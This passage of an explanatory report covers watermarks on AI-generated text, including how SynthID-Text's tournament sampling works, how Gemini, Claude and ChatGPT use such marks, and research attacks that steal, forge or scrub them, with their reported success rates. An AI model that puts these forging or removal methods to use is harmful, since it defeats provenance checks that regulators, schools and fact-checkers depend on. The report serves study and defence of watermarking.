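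The test gives each token a score based on this idea and calculates the correlation between the scores and the tokens' colours. If the two are unrelated, the correlation multiplied by the square root of the text's length follows a standard normal distribution, so the provider can control how often the test wrongly labels genuine text as forged.

Even genuine text can show a correlation, because predictable phrases are common and the real watermark barely affects them. To correct for this, the provider gives the first 25 tokens of the suspicious text to its own model, has the model write a continuation, and checks whether the correlations in the two texts differ.

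Gloaguen and colleagues report that, given enough text, the test detects forgeries by every learning-based attack they tried, including the one from 2024. When the correlation is 0.1, the simple version of the test needs about 960 tokens to reach a z-score of 3.1, which is more than twice the length of the average forgery in the 2024 experiments. A provider can pool several texts if it knows they share a source, but a single short forgery may not provide enough evidence.

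## Whether the attack carries over to the watermarks in Gemini and Claude

Since Jovanović and colleagues published their attack, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to watermark at least some of their models' text. None of the three uses a KGW watermark, so the success rates from the 2024 experiments don't apply directly to their products.

### The watermarks now in use

Google was first, adding SynthID-Text to the Gemini app and website in 2024 and describing the method in *Nature*. Google DeepMind also released the code with Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Developers can use it to watermark their own models' text and detect that watermark, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text*.

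EU law pushed other companies to follow. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated text in machine-readable form. The European Commission had issued a voluntary Code of Practice for this on 10 June, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), and Anthropic signed it in July. On 14 August, Anthropic announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic does not yet have a durable way to limit it to one region. The company is also adding it to older models.

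OpenAI announced its own watermark, textGrain, on 5 October. It covers eligible users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in the EU, and API customers anywhere can opt in, according to *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The detector catches about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a 1% false positive rate, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words, according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) also lists Meta's TextSeal among the watermarks in production.

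### A tournament instead of a green list

SynthID-Text leaves the model's logits alone and changes how the software picks a token from the resulting probabilities. Each step runs as follows:

1. The software feeds the secret key and the preceding few tokens into a hash function to get a seed. The context is four tokens long in the version that the ETH Zurich group later attacked.
2. The seed determines a list of random values for every token in the vocabulary, one for each round of a tournament. In the usual version each value is 0 or 1.
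3. The software draws candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely word can fill many places, and pairs them off. The candidate with the higher first value wins, and chance decides ties.
4. The winners pair off again and compare their second values, and so on. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

The default is 30 rounds with two candidates per match, according to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). A real tournament of that size would need more than a billion candidates, but the software can work out the winner's probabilities directly, one round at a time. Each round changes a token's probability p to

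p · (1 + g − q)

where g is the token's value in that round and q is the total probability of all the tokens whose value is 1.

Suppose the model gives "quiet" a probability of 0.5, "calm" 0.3 and "still" 0.2, and only "calm" has a 1 in the first round. Then q is 0.3, and "calm" rises to 0.3 · 1.7 = 0.51, while "quiet" falls to 0.35 and "still" to 0.14. The values are different in the next round, so another word may gain.

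The detector uses the key to recompute these values and averages them over the text. Ordinary text should average about 0.5, and watermarked text scores higher because tokens with more 1s are more likely to be chosen. Google DeepMind also describes a Bayesian detector, a small model that learns from examples to tell watermarked text from human writing.

KGW's δ boosts green tokens by the same factor at every step, which changes the model's behaviour even when averaged over all possible keys. Suppose a word has a 90% chance against a single rival, and each is green with probability one quarter. With δ = 4, the likelier word's average chance over all keys drops to about 78%. SynthID-Text is distortion-free because g and q both average one half in a tournament round, so the multiplier averages 1 and the word's average chance stays at 90%.

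The guarantee for a single token doesn't automatically cover a whole response. If the same four tokens appeared twice, the software would use the same random values twice and tend to repeat itself. SynthID-Text therefore turns the watermark off whenever the previous four tokens have already appeared together earlier in the response.

### Is there anything left to steal?

The 2024 attack looks for words that are more common in watermarked text than in ordinary text, so a watermark that changes no probabilities on average would seem to leave nothing to find. *From Trade-off to Synergy* (2025) calls watermarks that act on the sampling step immune to attacks of this kind. Its experiment doesn't test that claim, because it compares Unigram with a hybrid of a green list and a sampling-based watermark. The attack succeeded 69% of the time on Unigram and 18% on the hybrid.

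The argument is flawed because it averages over all possible keys, while a provider typically keeps one. With a fixed key, the same four tokens always produce the same random values and favour the same words. After 30 rounds, one word will often hold nearly all the probability. An attacker who saw the same context enough times would notice a very large shift in the word probabilities.

SynthID-Text is protected because most four-token contexts are rare, which limits the data an attacker can collect on each one. Pooling different contexts doesn't help, because changing any token in a context produces new values. The attacker is then in effect averaging over keys, and the shifts cancel out. SelfHash was easier to steal because a single token often decided the green list, which let the attacker pool contexts.

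*Probing Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text Watermark* (Jovanović, Gloaguen and Vechev, December 2024) confirmed that the shifts are there. The ETH Zurich group ran its fruit-list test for green-list watermarks on a local model with SynthID-Text and detected the watermark with a p-value of nearly zero. Detecting a watermark this way takes far less information than forging it, though, because the tester chooses the contexts and can repeat them.

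### The original attack on SynthID-Text

The same researchers then tried the stealing attack itself. They watermarked Llama 2 7B with SynthID-Text's default settings and otherwise kept the 2024 setup, with 30,000 responses, Mistral-7B as the attacker's model, and success measured at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The prompts were for creative writing.

To find out which parts of SynthID-Text mattered, they started from a KGW watermark and added the parts one at a time. For scrubbing, they used watermarked texts of about 1,000 tokens.

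| Scheme | Forgery succeeds | DIPPER alone scrubs |
|---|---|---|
| SelfHash | above 80% | 2% |
| Plain KGW | 82% | 26% |
| KGW with a longer context | 15% | above 90% |
| The same, with the tournament | 9% | above 90% |
| SynthID-Text (also skips repeated contexts) | 4% | above 90% |

Most of the protection against forgery comes from the longer context, which any KGW watermark could also use. But the tournament helps on its own. When Jovanović and colleagues added it to plain KGW without lengthening the context, the forgery success rate fell from 82% to 30%. They suspect this is because their attack assumes the watermark boosts all green tokens equally, whereas a tournament boosts them by varying amounts. Skipping repeated contexts also helps because it removes the watermark from some of the text the attacker learns from.

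Tripling the number of responses to 90,000 brought the forgery rate back up to 15%. The researchers concluded that forgery may be possible but much more costly. The added expense is small, since 90,000 responses would cost about $126 at the prices they used for the original attack. The Bayesian detector cut the forgery rate to 5%, probably because it partly learns to recognise the watermarked model's style, and the forger writes with a different model. The group's test for spoofed text worked about as well on these forgeries as on forgeries of KGW watermarks.

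SynthID-Text resists scrubbing poorly. An ordinary paraphrase removed the watermark more than 90% of the time, even from long texts, and stealing the watermark first raised this to nearly 100%. The longer context was again the main cause. The old trade-off between resisting spoofing and resisting scrubbing describes SynthID-Text well, as it does the Sum variant.

The 4% and 15% are better read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do, because the researchers did not adapt their attack to SynthID-Text. They asked whether a tailored attack, ten times as much data or a different method would do better.

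### Attacks that don't look for green lists

A different method is to train a model on the watermarked text. In *DITTO*, An, Park and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small Llama models on another model's watermarked responses, isolated what the training had changed, and used that change to forge the watermark. In their creative writing tests on SynthID-Text, the detector accepted 80 to 87% of the forgeries at a nominal false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, compared with 94 to 96% of the genuine watermarked texts.

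These figures are far above the 4% for the original attack, but on book reports the same method succeeded only 1 to 8% of the time. The detector also seems to have been poorly calibrated. It flagged 2% and 10% of the creative writing by two models with no watermark, when it should have flagged 0.1%. In addition, An and colleagues measured quality only by perplexity, which can be low even for dull or repetitive text. Still, a false positive rate of 10% can't account for an 80% success rate. This result is the strongest evidence so far that someone can forge SynthID-Text, at least when the attacker's model and the watermarked model come from the same family.

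Other researchers have attacked distortion-free watermarks that work differently. In *Toward Breaking Watermarks in Distortion-free Large Language Models*, Reynolds, Obitayo and colleagues (2025) estimated the secret key of a watermark designed by Kuditipudi and colleagues from a few samples of watermarked text. A later version, *Breaking Distortion-free Watermarks in Large Language Models*, describes recovering the key with adaptive prompts and a sorting algorithm, then using it to spoof the watermark. The experiments covered Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral-7B, Gemma 7B and the small OPT-125M.

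The attack matters less for Gemini and Claude than the title suggests. The scheme it targets uses a long sequence of random numbers as its key, and the software reuses that sequence directly, regardless of the text. An attacker who recovers the sequence can therefore forge the watermark. SynthID-Text hashes its key together with the context, so learning the values for one context reveals nothing about the values for the next.

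The attack in *RLSpoofer* (Huang, Gong and colleagues, April 2026) needs very little data. It uses 100 texts, each paraphrased by a watermarked Llama 3.1 8B, and reinforcement learning to train a small model to make text more like the watermarked versions. A rewrite succeeded if it passed the detector and kept the original's meaning. With Qwen3-4B as the attacker's model, the success rate was 52 to 58% on four green-list schemes (KGW, Unigram, EWD and SWEET). On two distortion-free schemes, it was 62% for PF and 36% for PMark. Simply training on 10,000 pairs had achieved 6% on PF and about 22% on PMark.

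They did not test SynthID-Text, and the PF result is fragile. The success rate was 62% with 100 pairs, but about 21% with 50 and about 25% with 200, although more data should help an attacker who is learning the watermark. A model trained only on SWEET's watermark could also forge PF's 47% of the time, even though text with one watermark shouldn't reveal the secret rules of another. Perhaps the two implementations shared a key, or the PF detector also responds to some other feature of the rewritten text. Until someone explains this, the 62% is weak evidence about distortion-free watermarks in general.

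Milis and colleagues found that context length had a much clearer effect. Attacks that learned from a collection of watermarked text could forge most test passages when the context was two tokens long, but no more than 3% when it was three. This fits the ETH Zurich result that lengthening the context did more than anything else to prevent forgery. It also makes DITTO's success on SynthID-Text more surprising, and independently repeating that experiment would be valuable.

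### Who may use the detectors

A forger who can check each attempt against the real detector doesn't need a high success rate. If each attempt had an independent 15% chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. If the detector were private, the forger would have to publish the forgeries without knowing which ones worked.

Anthropic currently limits its detector to a private preview. According to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the preview is for organisations such as regulators, police forces, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and schools, as well as businesses that must check their own Claude output under the Act. Anthropic plans to widen access over time. OpenAI has public tools for checking images and audio, but for text it is starting with researchers, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Milis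 and colleagues describe all current deployments as lacking a public detector, so Gemini's text watermark has none either. Anyone can run the open-source SynthID-Text detector, but it can't recognise Gemini's text without Google's key.

This secrecy has a drawback. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who in 2022 proposed the family of watermarks that includes SynthID-Text, said he was "disappointed" that the public has no effective detection tools, according to Byrne (2026), in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise*. The EU's requirements give reasons both for and against secrecy. The European Commission's (2026) assessment of marking techniques treated how easily people can verify a mark as one requirement, and how hard the mark is to learn and forge as part of another.

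Milis and colleagues measured how much a public detector would help attackers. They tested KGW and Gumbel-max, an older distortion-free watermark that TextSeal builds on. When the detector gave a score for every token, attackers could forge up to 79% of texts. Reporting only a p-value was nearly as dangerous. When the detector gave only a yes-or-no answer, forgery succeeded at most 1.1% of the time. Removal became somewhat easier, but plain rephrasing already worked 70 to 95% of the time without a detector.

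The 1.1% figure applies to attackers who had learned nothing about the watermark beforehand. An attacker who has already stolen the rules gains much more from such a detector, as the 2024 experiments showed. A provider could limit the number of checks per user, but it would still underestimate its risk if it relied on the 1.1% figure.

Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys and publishing a detector for only one. A forger who uses the public detector will raise the public score but not the private one, and the provider can test for the gap. In their experiments, the method also works with SynthID-Text and catches most careless forgeries. An attacker who stopped before the gap became too obvious still fooled both of the provider's checks 45% of the time, but needed a public detector that returned scores or p-values.

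### What a mark on Claude's text proves

Anthropic says that a detected watermark means only that Claude was probably involved at some point. The watermark doesn't show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it, and a translation by Claude carries the mark even though the ideas are someone else's. People may have changed the text afterwards. A missing mark proves even less, because the text may be short, heavily edited or written by another company's model. As with KGW, factual passages and code carry less of the watermark.

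These limits are sensible, but all of Anthropic's examples of misleading marks involve text that Claude processed. None involves a forger who puts the mark on text Claude never saw. If that became practical, we could no longer safely conclude from the mark even that Claude was probably involved. Still, a forger couldn't use the mark to incriminate a particular customer, because it contains no information about the user.

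### Research models and live products

All the attacks described above used open models that the researchers had watermarked themselves. The ETH Zurich group considered the Gemini app and website unsuitable for sending thousands of similar prompts. It tested the Gemini 1.5 API for a watermark and found no reliable evidence of one, which matched Google's statement at the time that only the app and website had it. As of early December 2026, no known public report describes anyone forging the live watermark of Gemini or Claude.

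That is less reassuring than it sounds, because someone without access to the detector couldn't confirm a successful forgery. Claude may also be easier to study than Gemini was in 2024, because its watermark covers the API and the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where customers routinely send many automated requests.

How well the laboratory results transfer to Gemini and Claude depends on settings that the companies haven't disclosed. Google has published SynthID-Text's algorithm but not the settings it uses in Gemini, and Anthropic has said only that Claude uses a version of that algorithm. A context of two tokens instead of four, for example, could make the watermark much easier to forge and harder to scrub. Replacing the key regularly would limit how much text an attacker could collect under each key.

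Removal is a more immediate problem. Tools that claim to strip Claude's watermark appeared within weeks of the announcement. Milis and colleagues examined one and found that its key step is to have another language model rephrase the text. They didn't run it on Claude's output, but Anthropic accepts that a complete rewrite removes the watermark.
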